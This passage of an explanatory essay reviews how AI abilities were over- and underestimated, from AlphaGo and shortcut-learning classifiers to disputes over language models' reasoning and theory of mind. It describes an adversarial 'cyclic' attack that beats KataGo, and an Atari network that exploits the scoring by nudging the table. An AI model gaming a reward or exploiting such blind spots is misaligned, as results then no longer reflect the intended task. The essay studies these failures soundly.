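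Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* observed that none of these techniques was a real breakthrough. Experts who knew all of them could still be surprised by how well they worked together, which may be part of why the forecasts failed. The sceptics of 1997 were right that Deep Blue's style of search would not work for Go, but they misjudged how long it would take to find a better method.

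### Lee Sedol and move 37

AlphaGo's next opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, who held the highest professional rank. Lee said he would win 5–0 or perhaps lose one game, according to the blog post *Move 37*. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that Schaeffer also expected Lee to win, while Hajin Lee, secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. Go experts had found errors in AlphaGo's games against Fan, but DeepMind improved the program for another five months, and that progress seems to have overtaken Lee's doubts. In March 2016 AlphaGo won 4–1.

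In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said it went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that imitated people, had put the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand. People sometimes mistake this number for AlphaGo's own evaluation of the move. Under the formula above, the search would have to try a move with a probability of 40% about 4,000 times before its bonus fell to that of an untried move at one in ten thousand. As *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out, move 37 must therefore have scored very well once the search tried it.

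Move 37 is impressive because AlphaGo chose it for its results in the search, strong players came to admire it, and AlphaGo won the game. Its low probability does not make it brilliant, since the network would give a terrible blunder a low probability too. After the match, Lee said it had shown "my weaknesses, but not the weakness of humanity", according to The New York Times.

### Beating KataGo

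KataGo, a free Go program that uses the same combination of networks and search, is stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Their first successful attack got KataGo to end the game too early, under scoring rules that computers use but human players mostly do not. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality, with some justification.

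The later *cyclic* attack needed no such rule. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. The attack also worked on other top programs without further training.

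Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the method and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. He drew its replies to other parts of the board while he closed the circle. He said a human opponent would have easily spotted the danger.

KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions, but another attacker, which used a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining up to 65,536 positions per move. The attacks had become less reliable, but neither the added training nor more search had removed the weakness.

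These attacks don't make AlphaGo's victory a false alarm. Lee lost four games of ordinary Go, and KataGo would beat him too if he played his usual style. But the attacks do show that a machine's high win rate is poor evidence of how well it plays in its worst games. If dangerous rings came up by chance in one game in 10,000, they would hardly affect KataGo's record against professionals, but an opponent who knew how to build one could win most of the time.

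It is harder to tell whether people have blind spots this bad, because nobody can train an attacker against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol. He would remember the last game and change his play. KataGo could not adapt during the original attacks, so the attacker's 97% win rate is limited evidence. The failed repairs are stronger evidence, because KataGo could learn from its defeats and still lost to variations on the same trick. Someone who uses KataGo to study professional games can mostly ignore this weakness, but it matters to anyone relying on the program to beat a stranger for money.

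## Classifiers that learned the wrong cue, 2016–2023

KataGo's blind spot hardly affected its results until someone learned to exploit it. Some programs that classify pictures or sentences have a more basic fault, because much of their good score comes from a cue unrelated to the task. Researchers often name this fault after Clever Hans, and they have found it with tests much like those Pfungst used on the horse.

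Developers build such a program, called a *classifier*, by collecting labelled examples, training the program on most of them and keeping the rest for testing. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, whether it relies on the horses in the photographs or on something that happens to appear beside them. The test examples come from the same collection, so they contain the same coincidences. A *shortcut* is a cue that goes with the right answer in the test data but fails elsewhere.

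Suppose that 90% of the sick patients' X-rays in a collection have a small printed arrow on them, and only 10% of the healthy patients' do. A program that detects only the arrow will classify 90% of the test images from that collection correctly. At a hospital that prints no arrows, it will classify every patient as healthy.

### A tag in the corner

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy.

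The team wanted to know which parts of a photograph each program was using. Their method starts from the program's score for "horse" and works backwards, dividing the score among the pixels. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heat map. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the older program's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where about one-fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

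A heat map is only a clue to what a program is doing, so the team also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older program's confidence that the picture showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older program's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Pfungst had done much the same with Hans when he made the horse tap whatever number Pfungst chose.

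The tag cannot explain every correct answer, because most of the horse pictures had no tag. When the team sorted the older program's heat maps into groups, they found that the program also used the horse and rider, and the wooden hurdles that often surround them. So it could recognise horses to some extent, but less well than its score suggested.

The neural network also had a shortcut: it used the padding around pictures to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so software padded the edges of the others, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories, and noticed it only when a computer grouped the maps for them.

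Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that scored better than people at the Atari game Pinball. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. The network could score highly in the Atari game, but claiming that it could play real pinball would be a false alarm, because a real machine would tilt after a few shoves.

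### X-rays from another hospital

In 2020 many researchers reported programs that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so developers often took those from one collection and images of people without the disease from another. A program could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the two collections.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built programs to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. They had 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from websites and figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. The programs did well on held-back images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

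The drop could have occurred because the Spanish images were harder to classify. Doctors tend to publish striking X-rays, while some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the drop remained, and simpler programs did no better.

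Heat maps often highlighted the letter that radiographers put on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of this letter differed between collections. The team swapped the letters between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of somebody without the disease. After the swap, the program's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the COVID-19 image. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds for the COVID-19 image as much, and only four raised the odds for the healthy image as much.

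Testing a program at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a program can score better at both by recognising men's chests. DeGrave and colleagues found that programs could recognise a patient's sex in images from new hospitals, and that patient position gave a clue to the diagnosis in both of their datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the programs' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained at new hospitals came from shortcuts.

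Chest drains are probably a shortcut of this kind. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a program can find many cases by looking for the tube. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell when the researchers left out images with drains. A program that relies on drains might pass a test at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs but be much less useful for patients who haven't been diagnosed.

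Better image collections can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This rules out only those two cues in the curated collections. Programs that DeGrave and colleagues trained entirely on Spanish images from one region also did badly on images from elsewhere, although the team had expected fewer shortcuts.

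The faulty programs probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one such program, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

### Leaving out part of the question

Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Researchers can also run the reverse test, removing information a program should need for the task and checking whether it still succeeds. By 2017 they had found that programs could choose the right ending for a short story without reading the story.

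In a common test of language understanding, a program reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, might be true or must be false. For two large collections of such pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, online workers read the first sentence and wrote a second one for each of the three answers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 34%.

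The workers wrote their sentences in predictable ways. To write something false, they often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the first sentence describes. To write something that might be true, they added a detail or a motive, which made the sentence longer. To write something that had to be true, they used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. The instructions may have encouraged this last habit, because their example changed two dogs in a field to animals outdoors.

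Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading programs that read both sentences. The best of them scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The lower score is still about twice what guessing would give, and those items are a harsh test because many of the usual cues point to the wrong answer in them. The programs had learned more than the cues, though less than one would infer from their overall scores.

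Even when a dataset contains a shortcut, a program trained on it may not use it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that three newer language models scored about 35% on MultiNLI items with the first sentence removed, no better than always giving the most common answer. But these models had been trained on complete pairs, and may have given the same answer nearly every time when a sentence was missing. The result therefore does not show that they ignored the shortcut in ordinary use.

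Researchers had reported accuracies as high as 94% at detecting Alzheimer's disease from the Pitt corpus, a collection of recordings of people describing a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a program on only the silent parts of the recordings, and it was right 98.9% of the time. Another program, trained on the participants' speech, classified them correctly 83.1% of the time from the interviewer's voice alone. The background noise evidently differed between recordings of people with the disease and people without it.

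| Task | Score with the whole input | Score with a part that should not be enough | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence pairs (SNLI)** | 86.5% | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| **Sentence pairs (MultiNLI)** | 77.0% | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| **Alzheimer's disease (Pitt corpus)** | 97.2% | 98.9% | about 50% |

For the sentence pairs, the whole-input scores come from the best of the three leading programs, and the partial-input scores come from the simple classifier.

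When Liu and colleagues removed the noise, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%, but accuracy on whole recordings was still 82%. Programs score about 80% on other collections too. The claim of near-perfect detection was therefore a false alarm, but the more modest claim, that a program can correctly classify about four recordings in five, largely held up. Some of the noise may remain, since 63.1% on the silences is still better than guessing.

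### Turning the argument round

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, seemed nearly as good as people at a test of argument. Each question gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the task is to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. For example, if the claim is that you should take an umbrella and the reason is that it is raining, the right assumption is that it is bad to get wet, and the wrong one is that it is good to get wet. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, report that BERT got 77% right in the best of 20 runs, while people without training averaged 80%.

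Niven and Kao suspected a shortcut because the questions required knowledge of the world that BERT had not been given. They trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run scored 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the questions. The assumption containing it was right in 61% of those cases. Choosing that assumption whenever possible and guessing otherwise would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. BERT must have used other cues too, especially since "not" was much less reliable in the test questions.

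They then balanced the test by adding a reversed copy of every question. If the claim becomes "you should not take an umbrella", the right assumption becomes "it is good to get wet". A program that looks only at the assumptions will make the same choice both times and be right once, so it must score exactly 50%. BERT's best run scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

This is stronger evidence than the 71%, because it does not depend on guessing which words BERT was using. The reversed questions were not much harder to read, since most of the reversed claims already appeared elsewhere in the data. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for BERT after training on 1,210 questions, but it does not show that a language model could never learn the task.

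### The network that saw the weather

The most popular story about a classifier learning the wrong cue may never have happened. In Fraser's (1998) version, the Pentagon trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It got every test photograph right, but its answers on a new set were random. Somebody eventually noticed that all the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and all those without tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

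Nobody has found an original study. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* traces the story to a 1992 article that Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of computer chess, co-wrote. The article already called the story a "legend". Later the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said the story came from him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. In his version, the tanks were in the sunshine. Marvin Minsky told another version, in which somebody had developed the two rolls of film differently.

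O'Connor (2022) found declassified records of a secret American project that tried to use Rosenblatt's perceptron to interpret photographs from 1963 to 1966. But this does not show that a network made the famous mistake, and Fredkin's account describes a listener's guess, not an experiment. For decades people have used the story to warn against trusting unchecked results, most of them without tracing its source. The horse tag illustrates the same problem and is supported by data.

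### None of 62

Researchers looked closely at all these programs because something seemed wrong, so the cases cannot show how often classifiers rely on shortcuts.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed programs for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that described a new program of this kind, and found 2,212 results, of which 415 seemed relevant. They then removed papers that did not meet basic standards, such as explaining how the developers had chosen the final model, which left 62. They judged that none of the 62 programs was of potential clinical use.

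In the preprint, which covers 61 papers, Roberts and colleagues found a high risk of bias in 54 and could not rule it out in the other seven. Only 13 papers reported a test on data from a different source, and one of those tests used data the program had already trained on. Several papers compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis*, a program trained on such data was useful only for telling children from adults.

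This is a genuine rate, because the reviewers searched by fixed rules and judged every paper that passed their checks. The papers they removed were less well documented, so including them would probably not have improved the result. But the papers were all produced within nine months, in an emergency, from small and poorly labelled collections, so it would be a mistake to apply the rate to a product that a company has spent five years testing in hospitals.

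The rate is also weak evidence about whether the programs could detect COVID-19 at all. Clinical use is a much higher standard than beating chance, and Roberts and colleagues were judging the evidence in the papers, so a program might have worked even though its developers had failed to show it.

### Counting leaks

*Data leakage* gives a program information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. In one study, a program predicted which patients had high blood pressure from data that included whether they were taking drugs for it. Another study made a claim about new patients, but images from the same patients appeared in both its training and test data. Contamination of language-model tests, in which the questions were already in the training data, is also a form of data leakage.

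*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers in which researchers had reported leakage in their own fields. These papers covered 17 fields and 294 affected studies. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list at Princeton, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

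Kapoor and Narayanan call their count of leakage cases a lower bound. Different fields use different names for leakage, which makes a systematic search difficult, and many fields may not have looked for it. Most reviewers also read only the published papers, not the code. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code behind studies that predicted civil wars. Four of these studies claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and correcting it largely eliminated the advantage. The two researchers say nobody could have found any of these errors just by reading the papers.

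About half of the sources on the list do not give the number of studies they checked, so the total of 648 cannot be expressed as a share of all studies checked. The other 20 do, and their results vary widely.

| Field | Studies reviewed | Studies with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 |
| Law | 171 | 156 |
| Computer security | 30 | 22 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| COVID-19 imaging | 62 | 16 |
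| Neuroimaging (2021 review) | 122 | 18 |

Those 20 sources found leakage in 560 of 1,014 studies, or 55%. Researchers are more likely to review a field, and to publish the review, if they suspect a problem there, so 55% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for machine learning in science. The law review alone accounts for more than a quarter of the affected studies, and without it the figure falls to 48%. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, gathers examples of shortcuts from medical imaging, language models, finance and other areas, but it can't be used to estimate a rate either, because it is a collection of failures.

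Leakage usually inflates the score, but it does not always make the claim false. A smaller effect may remain after correction, as it did with the Alzheimer's recordings. The number of affected studies also depends heavily on how leakage is defined. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of their article, counted all 62 studies in the table's COVID-19 row as affected. The later list counts only 16, although Roberts and colleagues had found none of the 62 fit for clinical use.

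These errors can also go unnoticed for years in prominent work. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer study in *Nature*. Other researchers had cited it more than 600 times before anyone discovered the leakage in 2023.

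## What language models were said to be unable to do, 2019–2024

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could continue almost any opening sentence in fluent English, and critics responded by listing things that it and its successors could not do. These lists are easy to check because many critics published the exact question, the wrong answer and the date. Claims that only described a failure held up much better than claims that no model trained on text would ever manage the task.

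### What text can teach

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the marks on the page, and meaning as the link between those marks and what a speaker wants to convey. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus has no useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

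John Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room answers correctly, so no test of a machine's answers can count against the argument. Bender and Koller's argument can be tested, because the octopus in their thought experiment fails to respond correctly. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and it failed in all five attempts. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone.

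OpenAI had described such a model, GPT-3, a few weeks before the paper was presented. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included some worked examples, and about 80% of three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. But it got less than 10% of five-digit additions right.

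One can still say that GPT-3 produced the right numerals without knowing what they meant, but an argument defended this way no longer gives us reason to expect a model to fail at sums or at giving advice about bears.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If you put a phone on a table and push the table, the phone moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, was answering such questions correctly. Perhaps nobody had written down the rule about phones and tables, but people often write about trays, carts and spilled drinks, and a model can learn a pattern that no single sentence states.

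In the same interview, LeCun said it was quite possible that intelligence is "just statistics" of a particular kind. His complaint was that text is the wrong thing to learn from, and he still holds that view. Brown University (2026) quotes him arguing that safe and useful machines need a "world model", which predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action. That may be right for robots, and the phone example doesn't refute it. Nothing refutes his remark that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat either, because he attached no test to it.

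### The grape juice test

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, attacked GPT-3 in an August 2020 magazine article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague ran their tests. One test described a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation was "You are now dead."

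The full results, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. Marcus and Davis called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those that the game answered sensibly. The tests therefore cannot show how often GPT-3 lacked common sense, but they do show that one failure was a poor guide to the next attempt. GPT-3 gave reasonable answers in 45% of the tests, even though the version in the game had failed on the same questions.

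In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, with one doubtful. In *My Bet*, he also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had added the published answers by hand. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. A model that gets each question right half the time, at random, will appear to have fixed about half of its earlier failures even if it hasn't changed.

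Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, which came to 80 questions after dropping repeats. By their strict marking, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. The wrong answers had become less bizarre, but Alexander's six prompts had made the improvement look much larger than it was.

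According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the prompts that Alexander had quoted from Marcus's articles on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus had already offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected them to find new failures, though he disagreed with Marcus about what those failures would mean.

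### Fried eggs for breakfast

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had once guessed that no mere chess program would beat everyone. In June 2022, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he reported that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions and got serious answers. GPT-3 gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. He called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea.

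But GPT-3 continues a text in whatever way seems likely, and questions in its training text usually have answers. A silly answer also stays in the conversation and makes another one more likely. Other people therefore changed the prompt to tell GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions. Slides on a National Academies page show it doing so for the Channel question and for one about transporting the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt.

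Readers who tried a similar prompt in the comments on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* got mixed results. In one reader's test, GPT-3 also called a question about President Harding's great-grandparents nonsense, apparently because it could not answer it. Another reader got better answers to many of the same questions with different settings.

A more interesting objection is that the instruction gives away part of the answer. Suppose GPT-3 assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense without the instruction, and a 1 in 3 chance with it. Raising that probability to 80% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 in the first case and only 8 in the second. An odd pairing of words, such as "Obama" and "prime number", might be enough for 8. The prompt therefore shows that GPT-3 could separate sense from nonsense to some extent, but Hofstadter was right that it did not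 do so unasked. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, rejected his questions without any special instruction.

### "Let's think step by step"

Elicitation can change a score far more than this. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and compared its usual answers with those it gave when they added a phrase after the question.

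| Words added after the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think." | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The model was the same in every row. Anyone who had tested it in the ordinary way would have made a false dismissal, reporting that it could hardly do these problems. The last two rows are controls, which show that extra words alone did not help. On a harder set of problems, the step-by-step phrase raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

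The phrase works because a language model produces each token in one pass, with a fixed amount of computation, then adds the token to its input for the next pass. Writing out the steps lets it use each intermediate result in later passes, instead of having to solve the whole problem in one. But the phrase cannot give a model an ability it lacks. It did little for small models, and it slightly lowered the large model's score on a test of common sense.

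Some arguments about what language models could never do overlooked the loop that feeds each token a model produces back in as input. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport argued that models like GPT-4 will never truly plan, however large they become, because signals pass through them in one direction without iteration. That describes how a model produces a single token, but it repeats the process hundreds of times to write a page. Hofstadter had thought similarly. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network that runs in one direction, and that this "just shows that I'm naive".

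### Invented references

One early complaint, that chatbots often made up sources when asked for them, has lasted much longer. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked 636 references in short papers that ChatGPT had written. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the references were to works that did not exist, compared with 18% with GPT-4. About a quarter of GPT-4's references to real works contained substantial errors.

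References are hard for a system that learns from patterns, because their form is easy to imitate but doesn't reveal which author wrote which article on which page. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's error rate on such arbitrary facts will tend to be at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in its training text. The paper adds that most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

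Search tools reduce fabrication by letting a chatbot look up a source, but they have not ended it. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk attacks people who call AI incompetent, yet he warns against asking a chatbot to find a half-remembered quotation, because it may supply a perfect fake if it can't find the real one. His warning is stronger evidence than another sceptic's complaint because it runs against his own argument.

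| Doubt | Who raised it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **A model trained only on text cannot add three and five** | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Right about GPT-2, but wrong when made about all such models |
| **GPT-3 lacks everyday common sense** | Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Overtaken by 2023 on the prompts retested |
| **No text-trained model will learn that a phone moves with its table** | LeCun, 2022 | Wrong when made |
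| **GPT-3 cannot recognise nonsense** | Hofstadter, 2022 | Partly wrong when made, and overtaken within six months |
| **Chatbots invent references** | Many users, from 2022 | Still standing, though less often true |

These are the famous doubts, so the table does not give an error rate for doubts in general.

### A raven with a key in its mouth

Alexander's dispute about pictures ended better than most because he and his opponent agreed on a test in advance. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut even when the prompt asked for it on the fox. This was a failure of *compositionality*, which means combining parts in the way a description requires. A reader named Vitor thought the failure was fundamental because it came from lacking an internal model of the world. Alexander expected slightly better language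 models to fix most of it.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's 2025 account, gives the terms. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. One prompt described a stained-glass scene set in a library, where a raven perched on a woman's shoulder and held a key in its beak. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

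| Date | Model | Prompts judged right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (outside raters) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (outside raters) |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Three months into his bet on image models, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff check the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. Among the pictures they rejected, the llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his premature claim. Forecasters on Metaculus were also overconfident. In *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a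 90% chance of a win by the end of 2023, but no model won by then. When GPT-4o later drew all five scenes correctly, the agreed judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, confirmed that Alexander had won.

Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test lenient. A model that draws a scene correctly 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.52. That may be why the scores rose slowly, on pictures that people could argue about. GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on its first attempt, which was stronger evidence than the bet required.

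In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for five figures in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times running. Alexander had reported a similar failure with a prompt in which a fox had to hold a basketball, read a particular headline and carry the raven. Vitor was wrong about the five prompts and about how long success would take, but "mastered" was too strong a word for a model that still lost track of details in longer descriptions. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

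### LaMDA and the bag of popcorn

People also credited language models with too much. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published a conversation in which it described feelings and a fear of being switched off. Google fired him. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (2022) found no evidence that such technology was sentient or conscious.

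Lemoine's evidence was weak because his questions invited LaMDA to say it was sentient. He had asked whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that she had never treated it like one, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. That explanation undermines his own transcript just as much. The writer Janelle Shane made the same point humorously by asking GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel and getting a fluent first-person answer. If a model will claim to be whatever its questioner suggests, its claim to be sentient has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Conversations of this kind can't settle whether a machine could be sentient.

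In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. These tasks test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are mistaken. In a standard task for children, Sam finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models by itself.

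Within weeks Tomer Ullman of Harvard, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), changed small details of the stories. GPT-3.5 had apparently learned how this sort of story usually goes. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It gave the same kind of answer when Sam could not read the label and when she had filled the bag herself.

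Kosinski then made his own test much stricter. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), each of 40 tasks had eight versions. In some, Sam had a true belief because she had looked inside or somebody had told her, and in half, the popcorn and chocolate changed places. A model solved a task only if it got all eight versions right. The version of GPT-3.5 that had scored 93% on the earlier test solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%.

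The fall from 93% to 20% makes GPT-3.5 look weaker than it was. A model that got each version right 82% of the time, independently, would pass all eight only 20% of the time. Still, the original claim was a false alarm about GPT-3.5, since a model that tracks characters' beliefs should also answer correctly when the story departs from its usual course. The claim looks much better for GPT-4, at least on short written stories. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds in past studies, but those children did not have to get all eight versions right.

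Later studies have tried to find out why models fail, which is more useful than reporting another score. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) found that models did well on the altered stories when the text stated that Sam recognised what was in the transparent bag. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because the models didn't connect "transparent" with "can see inside", rather than because they couldn't follow beliefs.

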